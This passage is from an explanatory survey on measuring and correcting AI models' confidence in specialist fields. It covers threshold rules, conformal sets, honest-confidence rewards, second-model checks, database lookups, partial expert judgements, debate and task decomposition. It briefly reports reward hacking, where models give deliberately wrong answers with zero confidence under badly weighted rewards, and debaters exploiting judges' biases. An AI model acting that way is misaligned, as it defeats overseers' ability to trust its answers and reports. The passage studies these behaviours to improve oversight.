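- Learn then Test also demands strong evidence, but it starts from the strictest threshold and works down, stopping at the first one that fails. This gives it a mathematical guarantee that the Beta rule lacks.

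In the example with 96 right answers out of 100, a model with a true accuracy of only 92% would get at least 96 right about 9% of the time. The two careful rules would therefore reject the threshold. The point-estimate rule also picks the lowest threshold that seems to pass, so true accuracy there tends to be very close to the target, and whether it is above or below is a matter of chance.

Brom tried the rules in four new domains, with 2,000 items in each. The models had to sort news headlines by topic, judge whether financial tweets were optimistic, rate the truth of political claims on a six-level scale, and tell fake Brazilian news from real news. The five models in each domain were Jev, Laya as released, and three copies of Laya trained on up to 8,000 labelled items from that domain. Brom tried each model with targets of 90% and 95%, making ten cases per domain.

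All the thresholds came from the domain's own labels. Brom drew many samples of labelled items, used each rule to set a threshold from each sample, and checked that threshold's accuracy on all 2,000 items. A rule met its guarantee if it missed the target in no more than 5% of the samples, with a statistical allowance for the limited number of samples.

| Domain | Point estimate | Beta rule | Learn then Test | Accepted per 1,000, Beta rule | Accepted per 1,000, Learn then Test |
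|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 517 | 331 |
| Financial tweets | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 842 | 532 |
| Political claims | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake news | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 999 | 999 |
| Total | 20 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 | | |

The last two columns are medians for the trained copies of Laya at the 95% target. The Beta rule's five failures were narrow, with estimated rates of missing the target between 4.2% and 5.0%. On headlines and tweets, the rule accepted many more answers than Learn then Test did, so an institution might reasonably prefer it where mistakes do little harm.

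The political claims inflate the totals for all three rules. The rules accepted none of these claims and sent them all to a person, so they couldn't break any guarantee about what they accept. Without that domain, the totals are 10, 25 and 29 guarantees met out of 30.

No confidence threshold could have picked out many reliable answers on the political claims, because the models gave very few. Even on the 20 claims where Jev was most confident, it was right only 45% of the time. The models did better when they had only to say whether a claim was on the true or false side of the scale, and 95% to 97% of their 100 most confident answers were then right. An overseer in a specialist field may sometimes have to ask a less precise question to get reliable answers.

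The audit supports careful thresholds as a method, but none of its domains needed specialists to label the data, as medicine and law do. News categories, for example, come with the articles. The results also show why labels from the right domain matter. Jev's ECE was 0.020 on the Portuguese assistant requests, but 0.076 on headlines, 0.087 on fake news, 0.162 on political claims and 0.171 on financial tweets. Laya's ECE stayed between 0.006 and 0.048 in these four new domains when Brom fitted its temperature on labels from each one.

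### When later questions differ

A small change in the questions can make a confidence threshold miss its accuracy target. Brom chose a threshold for Jev on the English assistant requests, aiming for 95% accuracy, and applied it to the same requests in 51 other language versions. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) stayed low, between 0.009 and 0.030, but the threshold met the 95% target in only eight of the 51 versions.

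In English, Jev was right on 96.2% of the answers it accepted, only 1.2 points above the target. It missed the target in any language where its accuracy fell by more than that, even if its probabilities stayed well calibrated. So a low ECE in a new field isn't enough to justify reusing a threshold from an old one.

Typing errors and related noise had a similar effect. They lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but the 95% guarantee failed in nine of twelve noisy conditions. Learn then Test failed in two of six checks even when the new requests came from the same dataset, and in the worse one it missed a 99% target in 30% of the samples. Tenants' questions to a charity would surely vary more than requests from a single dataset.

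Brom also simulated changes over time with Laya. In the first simulation, new kinds of request appeared partway through; in the second, two pairs of labels swapped meanings, much as an amended statute can reverse the right answer. With the original model and threshold, accuracy among accepted answers was below 95% in 94% of the periods after the change in the first simulation and 96% in the second. Choosing a new threshold in every period with Learn then Test cut these figures to 37% and 21%, but it took 302 and 572 new labels per 1,000 requests. At those rates, experts are doing about a third to more than half of the work, rather than labelling once for many later users.

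### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction uses labelled questions to choose a set of answers instead of a threshold for accepting one. For example, experts might label 99 multiple-choice questions. The model's miss on each question is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct option. If the 90th smallest miss is 0.85, then for each new question the system returns every option with a probability of at least 15%.

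The correct option will be in the set at least 90% of the time, on average. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its miss is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because it depends only on the order of the misses.

A bad model needs large sets to include the correct answer as often as intended. On the political claims, Brom's sets contained the correct rating 89% to 91% of the time, as intended, but they included an average of 3.9 to 4.6 of the six possible ratings. The size of the set accurately reflects the model's uncertainty, but an overseer who knows nothing about the subject still has to choose among about four answers.

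The guarantee depends on the new question resembling the labelled ones closely enough that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Exchangeability fails if the law changes, if doctors start sending only their hardest cases, or if the right answer is missing from the options, unless the labelled questions had the same problems equally often.

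The guarantee is also only an average over all questions. If 900 of 1,000 questions are about common conditions and 100 are about rare diseases, the sets could contain the right answer for 837 of the common-condition questions (93%) and 63 of the rare-disease questions (63%), which is 90% overall. At a clinic for rare diseases, the sets would then miss the right answer 37% of the time, even though the 90% guarantee is valid. The clinic could get its own guarantee by labelling its own questions, but rare diseases have few cases and few experts.

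### When the experts disagree

The discussion so far has treated each answer as either right or wrong. But dermatologists can disagree about whether a mole in the same photograph is cancerous, and a majority vote usually decides which answer counts as correct. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* why using that vote to correct an AI's confidence can do harm.

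Researchers built an artificial example with two groups of clear cases and a third group in which 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. A majority vote in the third group always gives the first label, so a model that puts 100% on that label matches the votes perfectly. Temperature scaling, a correction fitted to the votes, therefore made the model more confident. Calibration error against the votes, the usual test, fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, so the correction would have appeared to work. But the error against the label of a randomly chosen annotator rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

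The proposed remedy is to fit the correction to individual experts' labels instead of the result of a vote. Using one randomly chosen expert's label per case worked about as well as using all the experts' labels. If that holds more widely, an institution with a fixed budget should have its experts label different cases instead of voting on the same ones. The image and language tests used real disagreements, but the two medical tests used disagreements simulated from assumptions about which skin conditions doctors confuse.

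A corrected confidence of 70% means that about 70% of experts would choose that label. That may be the best answer anyone can give when the reading of a contract is disputed. But a biopsy can show that most experts were wrong about a mole, so a patient would rather have confidence that matches biopsy results.

### Buying a specialist model

Testoni and Calixto's results give an institution without labels little reason to expect better confidence from a model trained for its field. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found a case where the specialist model was worse. They compared a general Llama model with 8 billion parameters to UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text.

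One task was to choose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a gap that could be due to chance. The other task was to decide whether a word in a patient's notes was specialist jargon. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. On both tasks, UltraMedical's highly confident answers were right less often than the general model's, so it was more overconfident.

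The errors on the second task help explain this. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 words that the general model got right, and 367 of these were ordinary words, such as "tablet", that it had called jargon. Medical training seems to have made it quick to label words as jargon in any clinical note. When Keng and Sun adjusted the weight of the model's internal components, accuracy rose to 56.1%.

This comparison covers one pair of small models, and Keng and Sun couldn't separate the effect of medical training from other differences in how UltraMedical was made. MedGemma, the medical model tested on the Spanish specialty exam, was slightly better calibrated than its general counterpart. A buyer can therefore infer little about a model's calibration from the fact that it is a medical model, and still needs labelled answers to measure it.

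### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence accurately in the first place. The standard way to train a reasoning model is to reward it with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. That reward takes no account of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after its answer, and then subtract the squared error of that confidence:

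reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is a penalty that is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward by reporting its confidence honestly. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 if it reports 70%, and 0.40 if it reports 100%. The average reward for honest confidence is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

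The relative weights of the correctness point and the confidence penalty matter. If the reward were only the penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that the squared penalty is safe only if it is weighted no more heavily than the correctness point. With double the weight, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. They report that models learn to exploit badly balanced rewards on real datasets.

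### Results outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and GPQA's expert science questions.

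| Model | ECE, training domain | AUROC, training domain | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model trained to judge its answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Rewarded for right answers and honest confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

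Unlike temperature scaling, this training improved discrimination as well as calibration. Accuracy in the training domain was almost as high as with the ordinary reward (62.1% compared with 63.0%). Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its ECE on the other datasets from 0.46 to 0.39.

Calibration was much worse outside the training domain, where the ECE was 0.21, seven times the error within it. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that errors outside the domain are often still high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The average over six datasets can't show whether calibration was worse on expert science than on trivia, so it doesn't directly test the hypothesis about specialist fields.

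AUROC hardly changed, however, at 0.69 in the training domain and 0.68 elsewhere. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later found much the same with a newer model. Training it on programming with Damani and colleagues' reward gave an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.815 on programming. Training it on mathematics instead gave an ECE of 0.228 on programming, but AUROC was still 0.792. An institution that sorts a queue of answers by confidence might therefore benefit from calibration training in some other field, but the charity manager, who needs the confidence figure itself to be right, would still need labels from housing law.

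Fan and colleagues also found that the method lowered accuracy by two to three points compared with the ordinary reward, a larger drop than in the original study. The stated confidences bunched at a few values, so an institution had only 12 to 15 thresholds to choose from. Fan and colleagues' own method, which reads confidence from the relative probability of two special tokens, gave hundreds. After training on programming, its ECE on mathematics was 0.117, compared with 0.170 for Damani and colleagues' reward.

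Training a model to give calibrated forecasts may be harder. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) warn in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that reinforcement learning on outcomes degrades calibration in practice, though in principle a reward like the squared error should produce calibrated forecasts.

### How decision models learn their probabilities

Decision models apply the same idea to a whole list of options. TypeSafe, the company behind Jev, calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The method aims for calibration, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. TypeSafe hasn't published the reward, the training data or the architecture, so outsiders can only measure the result, which varies with the material. In medicine, Jev was well calibrated on rheumatology questions but too confident in many of its difficult diagnoses.

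*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), published by Laya's developer, describes a reward that combines several scoring rules, all of which give the best average score to honest probabilities. The developer also fitted temperatures during training, but the released software replaces them with different ones, and the documentation tells users to treat Laya's confidence as uncalibrated. Rewarding honest probabilities in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the confidence shown to users is calibrated.

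Reinforcement learning may not be necessary, and the labels may matter more than the training method. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that, when the correct option is known, using a squared-error reward is equivalent to ordinary training to reduce the squared error. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) trained existing language models on 261,561 labelled questions, using a standard method followed by temperature scaling. Two of these models roughly matched Jev's average accuracy on seven public datasets.

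Labels from the field can still improve a finished decision model. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* reports a test in which Jev had to say whether clauses in online terms of service were unfair to consumers in any of eight ways. With a cut-off of 50% for each type, Jev scored 0.50 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed clauses and false alarms. Cut-offs chosen on 1,000 labelled examples raised this to 0.75. The improvement relied on lawyers' knowledge of which clauses were unfair.

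Training for calibration also requires knowing the correct answers, but at an earlier stage. The reward used by Damani and colleagues depends on whether each answer is correct, so a developer can't compute it for a question that nobody can mark. If the answer key is wrong, the model learns to predict the key's mistakes. Much of this research uses mathematics and programming because they offer plenty of automatic checks. A tenancy dispute has no such check until a court decides it.

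## Checks that do not rely on the model's own confidence

Recalibration uses the model's own confidence and needs someone who can grade its answers. An overseer could instead ignore that confidence and consult a second model, a database, or an expert who knows only part of the subject.

### Why a model judges its own answers poorly

Models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models MMLU questions with one of the four options given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. They ran each case twice, once with the answer in the model's own earlier message and once with it in the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's message, by 16 points when the researchers measured it from token probabilities,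 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2 the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

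The charity manager can apply this finding for free by pasting the AI's answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right. In the experiment, moving the answer to the user's message cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues generally saw no clear separation between confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones, so the manager may get a lower confidence estimate without learning which answers to doubt.

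A model's confidence may also reflect little knowledge specific to that model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models to predict, yes or no, whether they could answer each question on six tests before trying it. The researchers then compared pairs of models. If confidence reflects a model's own knowledge, a model that predicts yes should do better on that question than one that predicts no. The average relationship was 0.037 on general knowledge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Even that disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy.

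One mathematics test seemed to be an exception, until Moran and Whiting found that the reasoning models were solving the problems while answering the question about confidence. That is useful, but it is a first attempt at the problem rather than a forecast.

In six of seven comparisons, the average yes-or-no judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than that model's own judgement, sampled 20 times. On legal questions, where only a Gemini Flash model was tested, neither was much better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). The AUROC was 0.474 for the model's own judgement and 0.532 for the average. On general knowledge, the AUROCs for two other models' own judgements were 0.622 and 0.731, and the average reached about 0.75 for both.

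A simple statistical model reached 0.788 using the wording of the legal question and of Gemini's reasoning, including features such as hedging words. The text therefore held useful evidence about which answers would be wrong, but Gemini's yes-or-no judgements reflected little of it, so its result may give less support than it appears to for the hypothesis that confidence fails in specialist fields. Extracting that evidence requires labelled answers, and the experiment didn't test confidence stated after an answer, which is what most overseers see.

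### Asking a second model

If models mostly share a sense of what is difficult, a second model could still help by knowing different facts. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model write an answer and a second model read it. The second model writes nothing. It only assigns a probability to each token of the answer, and the score measures how surprising the answer was:

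surprise = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

The score is 2 if the second model gives every token a 50% probability, and 100 if it gives every token 1%. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B's output gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, which flags a likely error.

On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was small on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems (0.623 against 0.584). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty did better when that model answered from memory (0.779 against 0.750).

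Gorbett and Jana also compared several ways of using a second model. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the second model's accuracy was more than five points higher than the first's.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, with a source passage | TriviaQA, from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise at the answer | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model's uncertainty while reading it | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
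| Second model asked if the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Second model answers too, and the answers are compared | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Comparing two models' answers worked best on all four tests. The surprise score's main advantage is that reading an answer takes less computing time than writing one, which matters to a company with millions of queries. An overseer with one question can put it to another model and compare the replies. Asking the second model whether the first model's answer was right was barely better than chance on three of the tests, although these were small models and a stronger one might do better.

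Gorbett and Jana argue that a different model of the same size is enough to check answers to knowledge questions, because on MMLU the score worked equally well whether the second model was slightly or much more accurate than the first. Research on scalable oversight has largely assumed that a checker must be more capable than the model it checks.

But models of the same size can differ in ability. In one of the most successful pairs, with an AUROC of 0.896, both models had 7 billion parameters, but the first scored 56% on MMLU and the checker scored 72%. An overseer with access to both could use the checker's answers instead. The checker was at least as accurate as the first model in every pair, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. When the two models were only one point apart on trivia, the AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.847 for the first model's own uncertainty. An overseer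 who already uses the best model available has only weaker models to check it with, and the study didn't test that case.

### When models share a mistake

A second model's agreement is little evidence that an answer is right if that model would have made the same mistake. In Demir's legal test, requiring two models to agree on a citation roughly halved the wrong citations, but 94 per 1,000 still passed the check.

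In law, different models often seem to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, as were models from the same company. A second model's opinion could therefore become less useful as models improve.

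Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, show how ignoring this affects confidence. They combined nine small models on 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice ones on general knowledge, science and common sense. Their method estimates how far to trust each model from how it agrees with the others, without using any correct answers. The combination was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best single model and 63.0% for a simple majority vote. But its average confidence was 99.1%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.223.

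The calculation behind that confidence treats the models' errors as independent. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and all three say yes. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If they always make the same errors, the probability is still 70%, because the second and third models add no information.

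The jury also draws eight answers from each model and treats each answer as independent evidence. If all 24 answers from three models matched, the calculated odds would rise to nearly 700 million to one. But a model that has learned something false can repeat it in all eight answers, as the medical tests showed.

When Rozza and colleagues counted each model's eight answers as one piece of evidence, average confidence fell to 0.917 and accuracy hardly changed. Counting repeated answers separately therefore explains about seven points of the 22-point gap between confidence and accuracy. Shared errors probably explain much of the rest. When two of the models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 40% of the time, at least ten percentage points more often than if their errors were independent. Models from different families shared errors about as often as related ones, so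 using models from different developers may not help. Accounting for shared errors in the calculation slightly lowered the jury's accuracy.

The jury can still help choose an answer. But an overseer who wants to know how likely that answer is to be right needs to recalibrate the jury's confidence, which again requires labelled questions.

### Looking the claims up

Errors in a database don't come from the text that models are trained on, so a database can catch mistakes that models share. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built software that picks out specific claims in a model's answer, such as a molecular formula, and checks them against scientific databases and physical laws. They tested it on four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, with 528 prompts about molecules and crystals.

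The share of checked claims that pass serves as a "trust score" for the answer. On the same 958 items, the trust score had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence. On a separate set of 484 items, recalibration cut the trust score's ECE from 0.111 to 0.060. Before recalibration, its Brier score on that set was 0.121. Giving every item a trust score of 81%, the average accuracy, would have produced a Brier score of 0.154, so the trust score separated right claims from wrong ones.

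The comparison gives the trust score an advantage, because Polat and colleagues took their correct answers from the same databases that the software consults, while the models had to rely on memory. It is still reasonable to use the software, since an overseer may look things up too. But the result is weak evidence of how well the score works on questions that no database answers, which are the ones where a laboratory most needs a warning.

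Even with the answers on file, the software could not check everything:

- It could read a formula in only 80% of the answers that should have contained one, and a space group, which describes a crystal's symmetry, in only 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half its formulas wrong, but the software caught almost none of them because the model wrote the numbers as subscript characters.
- For formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, it caught only 19% of the errors while the models were answering. For formulas it caught 82%.
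- It initially checked facts about molecules but not the calculations that used them, so it could approve a formula and miss an error in the molar mass worked out from it.

A database can also be unsuitable for checking answers. The software flagged 116 band gaps, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, as errors, but 107 were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database held calculated ones, which tend to be lower. An overseer without a chemist would have had no way of knowing that most of the flags were false alarms.

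The software worked well on claims it could read and check. When it sent the database value back to the model for correction, the share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%. The original errors were concentrated on obscure compounds, with the error rate rising from zero for well-known compounds to 58% for the most recent. The models' repeated answers also tended to disagree on the rarer compounds, and that disagreement flagged 86% of the wrong formulas. Disagreement therefore gave some warning in the most specialised part of the test, but across all formulas most of the flags were false alarms.

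### Experts who can only rule out one answer

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from experts' partial judgements. For example, a hospital may have many specialists but nobody who can diagnose a particular patient, though a cardiologist might still be able to say that the problem isn't the heart.

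Suppose each question has *K* options, each belonging to a different specialist. The hospital picks one specialist at random for each question and asks whether their option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the hospital has the right answer and sets the question aside as an ordinary labelled example. If the specialist says no, that option is ruled out, and each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

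If the model's answer is right, a reliable specialist will never rule it out. If it is wrong, it is one of *K* − 1 wrong options, so the specialist rules it out with probability 1/(*K* − 1). The share of answers ruled out is therefore (1 − accuracy)/(*K* − 1), which rearranges to

accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × share of the model's answers ruled out

If each question has ten options and 3% of the model's answers are ruled out, its accuracy is 1 − 9 × 0.03, or 73%. This calculation doesn't require anyone to know the right answer to any question.

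The same formula can test calibration. The hospital groups the model's answers by confidence, estimates each group's accuracy, and compares it with the group's average confidence. Here is an invented example with ten options and 1,000 partial judgements in each group.

| Average confidence | Answers ruled out | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 94.6% | ± 4 points |
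| 90% | 30 | 73.0% | ± 10 points |
| 60% | 45 | 59.5% | ± 12 points |

The model is overconfident in the middle group. If it were right 90% of the time there, specialists would have ruled out about 11 answers instead of 30. A hospital that had been accepting every answer given at 90% confidence would now have reason to stop.

The drawback is that this method needs many more judgements. With *K* options, matching the precision of one full label takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/accuracy partial judgements. That is about ten when there are ten options and the model is right 90% of the time. Estimating accuracy to within five points would then take nearly 1,400 partial judgements per confidence group, instead of about 140 full labels. With four options, it would take about 450. This is worthwhile only if partial judgements are much easier to obtain than full labels, or if full labels are unavailable.

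The formula works only if the specialist is chosen at random. A busy hospital might want to send each question to the specialist whose field matches the model's answer, since that person can confirm or reject it, but that specialist would rule out every wrong answer instead of one in nine. A model with 73% accuracy would then have 27% of its answers ruled out, and the formula would give an accuracy of −143%.

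A more dangerous error arises if specialists choose to exclude the most obviously wrong option. The model probably avoids those options too. If only 0.5% of its answers were ruled out, the formula would give an accuracy of 95.5%, however low the model's true accuracy was.

Specialists also make mistakes. If they failed to recognise one in ten of their own cases, the 73% estimate would fall to about 66%. Where specialties overlap, two specialists might both claim a patient or both turn the patient away.

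Questions with no right answer, which caused so much overconfidence in the medical tests, distort this check less. If all ten options are wrong, the random specialist rules out the model's answer a tenth of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 10% when the true accuracy is zero. That estimate is close enough to show that a model with 90% confidence in such answers is overconfident.

Yin and colleagues generated the partial judgements from existing answer keys, so they tested the arithmetic but not specialists' ability to make such judgements. On GPQA's science questions, 120 such judgements per run produced an average accuracy estimate of 59.2% for GPT-5-nano, compared with 59.5% from the full key. The estimated standard deviation of a single run was over nine points, so the close match was partly luck. It remains to be tested whether real cardiologists can reliably rule out heart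 disease in patients whom nobody can diagnose.

The method also measures groups of answers rather than single ones. It could help a hospital decide how much to trust a model's 90% confidence, but a patient learns very little from it if no specialist ruled out the answer they were given.

### Letting two models argue

Debate is meant to help an overseer check a single answer. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't spot a false claim alone will recognise it once the other system points it out.

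*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge, with 507 people in five experiments. People corrected their judgements, but weaker AI judges did not. People who were highly confident after the debate were also more reliable, so an overseer could use their own confidence after a debate as a warning signal. This is encouraging because lay people who chatted with one model in the study by Bowman and colleagues were far too sure of their shared answers. But ten discoveries are a small sample of science, even with 507 participants.

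An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had a different result for AI judges. It used disputed claims about COVID-19 and compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. With debate, AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5% of the time, and human judges 70.1%. The subject may explain the difference. An AI judge's training data includes a great deal about COVID-19, but it may include too little about an obscure discovery for the judge to follow the argument. If so, an overseer can't safely leave the judging to a cheap model in the very fields where few people can do it.

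Debate has weaknesses that matter for the law and medicine cases. If both sides defend wrong answers, the judge can only choose between them, and neither side has a reason to mention that the right answer is missing. Debaters trained to win may also learn to exploit the judge's biases, as the story-answering model exploited its evaluators' biases.

### Splitting the question into parts

Task decomposition breaks a hard question into smaller ones that the overseer can judge. The charity manager can't tell whether a landlord's notice is valid, but can check that it is dated, names the right tenant and gives the number of days the statute requires. The smaller questions must still cover the whole of the original one between them. If the model's own confidence decides which parts people see, as it did in the work of Xu and colleagues, the check depends on that confidence again.

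The chemistry study shows that checking separate facts can miss errors in the final answer. Polat and colleagues set 52 tasks in which the final answer depended on a fact the software could check, such as the molar mass of a compound with a given formula. Checking and correcting those facts didn't help. Final answers were right 83% of the time without the checks and 80% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the claims the software flagged had no bearing on the answer. When the software also checked the final calculation, accuracy rose to 90%, with most of the gain in one model.

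A molar mass calculation has a definite answer at every step, but many specialist questions don't. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to plans to have AI agents do the research that decides whether the next AI system is safe. Some of that work, such as proving a theorem, has clear standards. Other parts are "fuzzy", meaning that reasonable experts disagree about them and human judgement may be wrong in a consistent direction. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a system's behaviour after release. If the research is split into smaller tasks, somebody still has to make that judgement as one of the tasks.

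Combining the parts is another such judgement. Ten experiments may each be sound but share an assumption, and if that assumption is wrong, all ten will mislead. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and decomposition may fail because neither has a good way to combine evidence with linked errors. The nine-model jury had this problem on a small scale, and an answer key revealed it. A safety assessment has no answer key, so a mistake could go unnoticed until a dangerous system has been released.

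The objection rests on an argument rather than an experiment, and it applies less to fields where errors soon come to light. A chemist who makes the wrong compound will usually find out. In tenancy law, the strength of the objection depends on the notice. If the statute requires two months and the notice gives six weeks, the manager can find the fault by counting. But if the case turns on whether the landlord acted "reasonably", two solicitors may disagree, and the manager will have to rely on somebody's judgement however the question is divided up.
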